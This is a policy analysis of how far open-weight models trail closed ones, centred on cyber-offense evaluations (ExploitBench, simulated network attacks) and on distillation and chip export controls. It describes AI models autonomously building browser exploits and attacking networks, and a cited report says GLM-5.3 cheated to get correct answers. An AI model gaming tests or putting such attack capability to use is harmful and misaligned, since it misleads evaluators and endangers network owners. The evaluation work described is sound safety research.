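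## How far open models trail the leaders

In Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 came just behind the best American models. Government testers found it much further behind. Published estimates of how far the leading open models of 2026 trail the leaders range from about four months to about eight. These findings differ partly because people measured the gap in different ways, and partly because they had different ideas of what it means to be near the frontier.

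### Three meanings of "near"

Most estimates give a capability lag, which is the time between a leading model's release and the release of a follower that matches it on a stated test. If an open model released in June does as well as a closed model released in February, the lag is four months. A score gap is the difference between the follower's score and the best model's score on the same day. One can also check whether the follower has reached a fixed level of dangerous capability, such as writing a working attack on a web browser without human help, regardless of what the leaders can do.

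A lag translates into a score gap only through the speed of progress. If the best score at time *t* is *S(t)* and the follower is *L* behind, then the gap is

$$G(t) = S(t) - S(t-L) \approx rL$$

where *r* is the rate at which the best score rises. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise in the best score at about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a lag of four months is a gap of 15 × 4/12 = 5 points.

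The approximation holds only while *r* is steady. If the leaders sped up to 30 points a year, the same four months would come to 10 points. If they stopped improving, the follower would close the gap within four months without speeding up. If a leader jumped 12 points overnight in April, the gap would grow from 5 to 17 points in a day, but the lag would still be four months. It would stay at four months if the follower made the same jump in August, though nobody would know before then whether it would.

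A lag therefore measures how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. It doesn't predict when the follower will reach today's leading level, though people often use it that way. It also doesn't measure danger, since a follower could stay four months behind for years while going from harmless to dangerous.

### American tests of general ability

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but still behind the leading American models. It trailed OpenAI's GPT-5, then three months old, on seven of eight tests. It scored 89.3% against GPT-5's 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but 40.0% against 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. It beat Anthropic's older Opus 4 in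 graduate-level science and mathematics but trailed it in software engineering and on both cyber tests. CAISI did not give the gap in months, and no single figure would describe all of these results.

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those release dates imply a lag of six months overall and four months on cyber tasks.

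To compare models across many tests, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In simplified form, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability *p*, where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(a-d)/400}$$

A model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving the task. If it used to solve half of the tasks at some difficulty, it now solves about 91% of them. Another 400 points take it only to 99%. Equal improvements in ability thus look smaller and smaller as a test's scores approach 100%, and a gap can seem to vanish because the test has become too easy. Some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that this has happened (scores in per cent):

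| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
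| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser engine) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The gap on mathematics and science is almost gone, but on PortBench and ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored at most about half as much as Mythos Preview. Depending on which rows they cite, people can honestly argue that open models have caught up (the first two) or that they haven't (the other three).

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI thought it was probably the best open model for coding, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a software test CAISI wrote itself. Developers cannot train on PortBench because, unlike the usual tests, it is not public. CAISI's result is more convincing than Z.ai's. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and it reproduced two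 of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 could work as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, about as well as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. CAISI's figures do not support this for cyber work, where both closed models scored well above GLM-5.2.

### The British cyber tests

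In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

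The Institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

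The other kind of test was the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from a foothold inside it. The range called The Last Ones imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Completing it requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in cyber even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this range was therefore presumably more than seven months, longer than the headline figure of 4 to 7 months. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of what it was doing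 over a long task.

The claim that the lag shrank may well be true, but it rests on two models from 2026, one of which did badly on half of the evidence, and that is too little to establish a trend. AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April. GLM-5.2 matched the leaders of February, so its lag in time was short, but it performed far below the leaders of July.

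The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public and judged it significantly below the leading models but better than GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven runs out of ten.

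One success in ten runs is a low rate, but an attacker can try again. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, ten runs would produce at least one success about 65% of the time, though a rate estimated from a single success is very uncertain. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in. Unlike the range, real networks have defenders and alarms.

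The joint test also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and it has to build the most powerful attack it can. A program runs the attack and checks for 16 abilities, from reaching or crashing the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program. The score is the share of these abilities that the model demonstrates across all 41 flaws.

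K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, but K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the step that would let an attacker take over a target. The best closed models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 had closed part of the score gap by getting further through the earlier steps.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports similar results. K3 was the first open model to solve any scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on the suite at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026. K3 solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest suite, which require finding new vulnerabilities in real software.

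### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic said it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave it to selected defenders so that they could fix their software before others had a comparable model.

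On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained it on cyber tasks in controlled environments and considered it so capable that it held the weights back for two more weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that the improvement came from more post-training. By Z.ai's figures, this raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months. The company also said its systems had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, but it had publicly disclosed only 53, so outsiders could check very little of this claim.

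On 17 September, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI had estimated the same cyber lag for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 was vastly more capable, but the lag stayed the same because the leaders had made their jump in April and GLM-5.3 largely repeated it in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on the cyber version of Epoch's index.

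Anthropic also tested the model, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, sells closed models, and was considering a stock market listing at the time, so it had an interest in presenting a free rival as dangerous. It had no obvious interest, though, in telling customers that the rival was nearly as good as its own restricted model.

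Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Chance alone would often produce a difference that small. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives results from an internal Anthropic test that asks for full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks, Mythos Preview on 6, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on none. The two-task difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is too small to mean much, and even GLM-5.3's four successes against none are fairly weak evidence that it is ahead of the other two models.

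Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two known flaws, with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40 in fees. These demonstrations show that GLM-5.3 can do more than repeat published attacks, but skilled people were involved, so they don't show how often it would succeed for an ordinary criminal.

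GLM-5.3 looks weaker in Irregular's results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test that was not identical. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. GLM-5.3 seems close to Mythos Preview at building an attack on a given flaw, but much further behind the newest closed models at running a whole operation.

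### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates in months, counted from release to release, are these:

| Open model | Evaluator | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General ability | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Simulated network attack | Probably more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | 6 months |
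| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, in The Straits Times | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation in the estimated lag comes from the choice of domain. The two government institutes, AISI and CAISI, agree almost exactly on GLM-5.2's lag in short cyber tasks, but the estimate grows when AISI tests long operations or CAISI adds software, science and mathematics. Z.ai focused GLM-5.3's post-training on coding and cyber, so the model's lag in those areas probably understates its lag elsewhere. At the launch, KrASIA likewise described progress in a narrower set of capabilities that did not put Z.ai ahead of Anthropic or OpenAI more broadly.

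The effort that evaluators put into getting the best out of a model (elicitation) can matter even more. The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an example from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Institute ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench with one attempt per flaw, and the model averaged 0.61 points out of 16. GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80, so the new model seemed much worse.

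The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had scored low because, on 32 of the 41 flaws, it never called the tool that runs and scores an attack. Anything it had built for those flaws earned nothing. The Institute then changed three settings together. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new input, kept the reasoning it received in the running record, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, nearly fourteen times the original figure, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. The Institute could not tell which of the three changes had raised the scores.

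Several groups have now run the same 41 flaws, and their scores, converted to percentages, show how much the set-up matters:

| Who ran ExploitBench | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, original settings | 17.5 | 3.8 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | 21.0 | 52.1 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | 21.4 | |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | 24 | |
| Z.ai | 24.4 | 54.4 |
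| CAISI, September 2026, best of three attempts | | About 61 |

Apart from the faulty run, every result puts GLM-5.3 above 50%. The developer, an American agency and a Japanese one have different interests, so their agreement supports Anthropic's claim about exploit building more strongly than anything in Anthropic's own post. The table also gives reason to be cautious about low scores in general. Evaluators usually know their own country's leading models well and may first use an open model on the day they test it. AISI did no special tuning for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores dropped by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

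Familiarity with a benchmark, by contrast, inflates scores. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, as are their fixes and some analyses, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Irregular looked into this with a different test, in which GLM-5.3 had to find vulnerabilities that the testers had planted in open-source code. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by giving the model an early clue and sometimes only by confirming a finding it had already made. Closed models also recall code, so the level of ability that a test appears to show is in doubt for them too. The effect on the lag is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether the followers benefit more than the leaders.

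Limits on tokens and time also matter, though perhaps less than one would expect. On another test, ExploitGym, Z.ai reports that its GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks when given two hours and 130 when given six. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, each open model still matched the same closed ones. But the cost of using the same number of tokens varies widely between models. At advertised prices, a full run on AISI's cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. A comparison at equal cost would show the open models closer to the leaders and would be more relevant for a criminal with a fixed budget.

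The last difficulty is that developers now keep some leading models from the public. Mythos Preview was the clearest case in 2026. GLM-5.3 matched it on exploit building just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag would be longer if counted from the model's completion, since Anthropic must have had it for some time before the announcement. Counting from general release would give no lag at all, because Anthropic never put it on general sale. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 also comfortably beat Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model that anyone could buy, which scored 32.6%.

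Even that comparison overstates how useful closed models are to an attacker. The government institutes tested the American models with the service's safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. Paying customers get the version with safeguards. For somebody whom no developer would trust with special access, an open model that trails the leaders by four months may already be the most useful one available.

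### Whether GLM-5.3 is frontier AI

The 2023 definitions give different answers for GLM-5.3, as it stood in August 2026:

| 2023 definition, or later version | Does GLM-5.3 qualify? |
|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues: highly capable, and could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety | Probably |
| UK government: matches or exceeds the most advanced models | No, except perhaps at building exploits |
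| White House, July 2023: more powerful overall than the industry frontier | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023: exceeds the most advanced existing models | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, later: outperforms all models widely deployed for at least 12 months | Almost certainly |
| Gradient Institute: matches the best models and may be dangerous | No |

A four-month lag fails the British definition, while the Forum's later one allows up to twelve months. In August 2026, the Forum's definition meant comparing open models with models from August 2025 or earlier, and CAISI had already found the weaker GLM-5.2 similar to a model from December 2025. All the estimates above fall between zero and twelve months. As long as the lag stays in that range, leading open models will count as frontier AI for the Forum but not for the British government, regardless of what they can do.

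Applying the definition by danger takes more judgement. The case for counting GLM-5.3 as a frontier model is that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could build attacks, and several independent tests suggest that GLM-5.3 has nearly the same ability. Running all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost the Japanese institute an estimated $679, so a user would not need much money. If Mythos Preview was dangerous in Anderljung and colleagues' sense, it is hard to see why GLM-5.3 would not be, especially as its safeguards are weaker and users can remove them.

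There are two decent objections. The first is that the tests isolate V8 from the rest of the browser. In a real browser, V8 runs inside a sandbox, which limits the damage if an attacker takes control of V8, and the Japanese institute stressed that its results do not show an escape from the sandbox. Anthropic's file-reading attack does suggest, though, that GLM-5.3 can sometimes get further with expert help. The second objection is that Mythos Preview may be much stronger in ways that ExploitBench doesn't test. Epoch's lag of six to seven months fits this view, since it puts GLM-5.3 level with models from before Mythos Preview's announcement. Given these objections, nobody has established severe danger, but the definition by danger does not require that, so GLM-5.3 probably meets it anyway.

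Anderljung and colleagues counted only added risk, so the next open model as strong as GLM-5.3 may not meet their definition of frontier AI. GLM-5.3 added a good deal of risk in August 2026, when closed models of similar ability came with restrictions, but a later model that only matches it will add much less.

GLM-5.3's results are consistent with the premise that dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier. In the tests described here, closed leading models were the first to build complete browser attacks and finish the multi-stage scenarios, and open models followed some months later. A regulator that watched only the leaders would have learned in April that such attacks were possible. But if it had used the British definition to decide which models to test, it would have examined Mythos Preview, which was available only to a few trusted partners, and passed over GLM-5.3 even though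 anyone could download it.

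## Whether the followers depend on the leaders

Leading open models trail the closed ones by months. If the followers come this close only because they draw on the leaders, much of the 2023 approach would still work, because a government that acts on the few leading companies would also indirectly determine how fast everyone else moves. This argument needs three premises.

1. Followers get near the frontier only by using the leaders' methods, the leaders' outputs and American-designed chips.
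2. The leading companies and the American government can cut these off.
3. Followers could not soon replace what they had lost.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) comes close to this argument, claiming that Chinese advances depend "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China made a similar claim in November 2026. But "in significant part" is much weaker than "only". A follower that loses a useful but replaceable input still reaches the same capabilities, somewhat later.

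### Borrowed methods and cheaper training

Followers start with far less compute than leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind the GLM models, now called Z.ai) combined. For each way of catching up, Epoch asks whether it helps followers more than leaders. A trick that halves training costs doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in compute if both sides adopt it.

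Copying methods helps followers to some extent. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less training compute, and a small academic team came close to AlphaFold 2's results within seven months of its release. Knowing that something works saves a follower many failed experiments, but the follower still has to find out how to make it work and then complete a training run that may take three months, while the leaders keep improving. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they probably would not do if copying were enough. The leaders can also read what the followers publish.

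A regulator can do little about this kind of borrowing. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, even though OpenAI never published its method.

Training also gets cheaper for everyone. *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition*, published by Just Security in early 2025, estimates that better algorithms halve training costs every eight months, and that the final training run for a GPT-4-level model should by then cost about $3 million. The leaders apply the same improvements to much larger clusters, so falling costs alone don't bring followers closer to the frontier. But they let more developers reach any fixed level of ability, including a dangerous one, even if nobody queries a leader's model.

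### What distillation can transfer

In the strict sense of the word, which dates from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher assigns to each possible next token. Companies that sell access through an API don't reveal the information this requires, so followers work with the teacher's text, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Its author, Nathan Lambert, helped to build the open model Olmo 3. A typical campaign has five steps:

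1. The follower writes or generates prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as fixing code with the help of tools.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with the reasoning if possible. Developers often hide the full reasoning, so the follower may ask the teacher to write out the steps behind a finished answer.
3. It throws out wrong or badly written answers.
4. It trains its own model to predict the remaining text token by token. This is also why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude.
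5. It runs reinforcement learning on the result.

The teacher can also grade the student's answers or invent tasks for it, but in the last step the student has to learn from its own attempts, as R1 did. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they may be nothing like what the student would have written. Lambert points out that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a follower needs chips no matter how much text it has collected.

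*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, learned from the outputs of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52 to 55% after training on the three models' reasoning. On MATH, which is harder, the reasoning helped much less, with scores of 12 to 16% compared with 11% for answers alone.

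A larger student keeps more. DeepSeek fine-tuned four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's outputs, with these results (in per cent, as Epoch lists them):

| Model | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
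| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses more than half of it on the other two tests, so looking only at MATH would make distillation seem to transfer nearly everything.

### The accusations

OpenAI began to raise concerns about distillation privately soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (AP, carried by Michigan Public, 2026). DeepSeek's paper on R1 concedes only that the web pages in its pre-training data included answers written by OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party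 routers that hid where the requests came from (Seetharaman and Arámburo, for Reuters).

Anthropic's report followed on 23 February. It described more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought Claude's coding and tool use. DeepSeek asked Claude, among other things, to grade answers and to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that Chinese censors would accept. Anthropic released a new model while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to that model.

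In a memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, also accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026)). Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) notes that, by Kratsios's account, the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals. This weakens the argument that followers depend on leaders, because if distilled models fall well short of the originals, distillation can't fully explain cases where a follower has caught up.

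In July Kratsios said the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the Chinese embassy called the charge "entirely unfounded" (The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). A research centre at Fudan University had attributed the April memo to American unease about China's progress, especially in open models. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict the claim that the campaigns took place.

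The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Anthropic counted the exchanges in its own logs, and the count is probably about right. It identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment patterns and account data that it says matched particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. Outsiders can't check this, though Anthropic says other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. The charge about Fable rests on Kratsios's word. The count of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the finished models, which the dependence argument has to establish.

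### How much distillation contributes

Lambert tried to estimate the effect from outside. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. He thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. It was less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used to fine-tune its small R1 models, whereas MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about sixteen times that number. Still, he did not consider distillation crucial to what these laboratories could do after post-training. Volume is a crude measure, since the outputs of a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse.

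Epoch's estimate is higher. It found weak evidence that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs by several times across a broad range of tasks, and by far more on a narrow test such as MATH. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo's recipe, so Epoch treats that figure as an upper bound on the reduction from distillation. It doubts that the reduction is enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

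A rough calculation shows what such a saving might be worth in time. Suppose a follower has 1/*G* of the compute that a leader used to reach some level of ability. Distillation divides the compute it needs by *d*, and better algorithms halve it every *T* months. If the follower's own compute stays constant, it reaches the leader's level after

$$t = T\log_2\frac{G}{d}$$

months. With a tenfold gap and a halving every eight months, that is about 27 months without distillation and about 11 if distillation cuts the requirement to a quarter. The measured lags are shorter than either figure, so the formula leaves something out, most obviously the growth of the followers' budgets. The difference of 16 months is also too high as an estimate of what a complete ban would cost them, because it assumes they would find no substitute.

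The followers could probably manage without the leaders' outputs. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that American laboratories get similar data from human experts, whom they pay through companies such as Scale and Mercor, and that Chinese laboratories use model outputs mainly because they are cheaper. China has plenty of experts too. A follower can also have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the correct answers. R1-Zero learned to reason without any worked examples, although its pre-training data contained some OpenAI answers, which makes it slightly weaker evidence. Beren isn't neutral, because he works at Zyphra, which itself distils from other models, but his technical point is sound. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reaches a similar conclusion from the business side. It expects that losing distillation would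 be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have rich data of their own.

The argument about Kimi K3 is harder to settle. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable probably played no part in K3 because the dates don't fit. The American government had withdrawn Fable over security concerns about a month before K3's launch, and fine-tuning on a teacher's answers comes early in a long process. Lambert is inferring Moonshot's schedule, and Kratsios's charge depends on information that outsiders haven't seen. Moonshot could have used older Claude models whether or not it used Fable.

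The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's test results show signs of distillation. K3 did well on general benchmarks, but its ExploitBench score was less than half the leading American models' average. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of advanced hacking. That is a reasonable guess, but K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put little effort into cyber training.

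GLM-5.3 is the more telling case because it became good at hacking, which Z.ai credits to its own post-training. Z.ai could not have bought access to Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that GLM-5.3 nearly matched, and according to The Decoder, the models it could buy access to had filters against hacking requests. If so, GLM-5.3 could have learned very little about exploits directly from Claude's answers. Distillation may have improved its general coding ability, and nobody outside Z.ai has verified how the model was trained. On this evidence, though, followers depend least on the leaders' outputs for hacking, where the dangers are most serious.

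### Access to chips

Dependence on American-designed chips is much better established. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concludes that the company got the hardware it needed through gaps and delays in the export controls. Epoch reported in April 2026 that Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, had recently said the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions after K3's launch is also a sign that chips are scarce, and it costs the company more than a complaint would.

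A Chinese developer can get advanced chips by buying them with a licence, renting time on them abroad, or smuggling them. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, widened the legal market. It ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell China the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips. In May the bureau narrowed the market by reminding sellers that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too (Tolomia (2026)).

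The evidence on illegal supply is mostly official claims. In February 2026 a senior American official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip. In July Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely" for training. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan (2026), in *White House*), though Nvidia has an interest in fewer restrictions.

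For years, renting was the easiest way for Chinese companies to use advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as the controls on China tightened. A rule of October 2023 barred exports of chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not expressly address whether this covered chips in a Malaysian data centre that a Chinese company used over the internet, and many companies assumed it did not.

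On 16 November 2026 the bureau released an interim rule on such remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts providing such access. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, and that the rule also covers the use of remote access to train models for Chinese companies.

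The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With 750 chips of similar speed, V3's training would have taken about five months, and the extra training for R1 eight days. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips from a single provider to train a model like R1 without a licence. Kimi K3 is much larger and presumably needed far more computing power, so the rule should matter more at today's frontier.

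The restriction on remote access may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and that it had supported a bill to give itself authority over remote access. The bureau now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered the practice.

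Lambert and Anthropic disagree about how much distillation matters, but both support the view that chips matter more than account bans alone. Lambert calls API access a shortcut to more compute, since a follower pays for text that it would otherwise need its own chips to generate. He expects limits on chip sales to have far more impact than attempts to stop distillation. Anthropic sees a further reason for export controls in the chips needed to exploit stolen outputs at scale. These controls give a government a way to constrain the followers, but they fall on chip makers and data-centre operators, so they do not justify putting the duties on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

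### What partial dependence means for the number of developers

Followers also produce methods and data that others can use. Epoch names two original methods from DeepSeek: GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, and multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. American developers can use both because DeepSeek published them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling itself but began fine-tuning it with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Epoch still credits the biggest advances, such as the transformer architecture, scaling laws and reasoning models, to companies with a great deal of compute, so the leaders probably contribute more than the followers.

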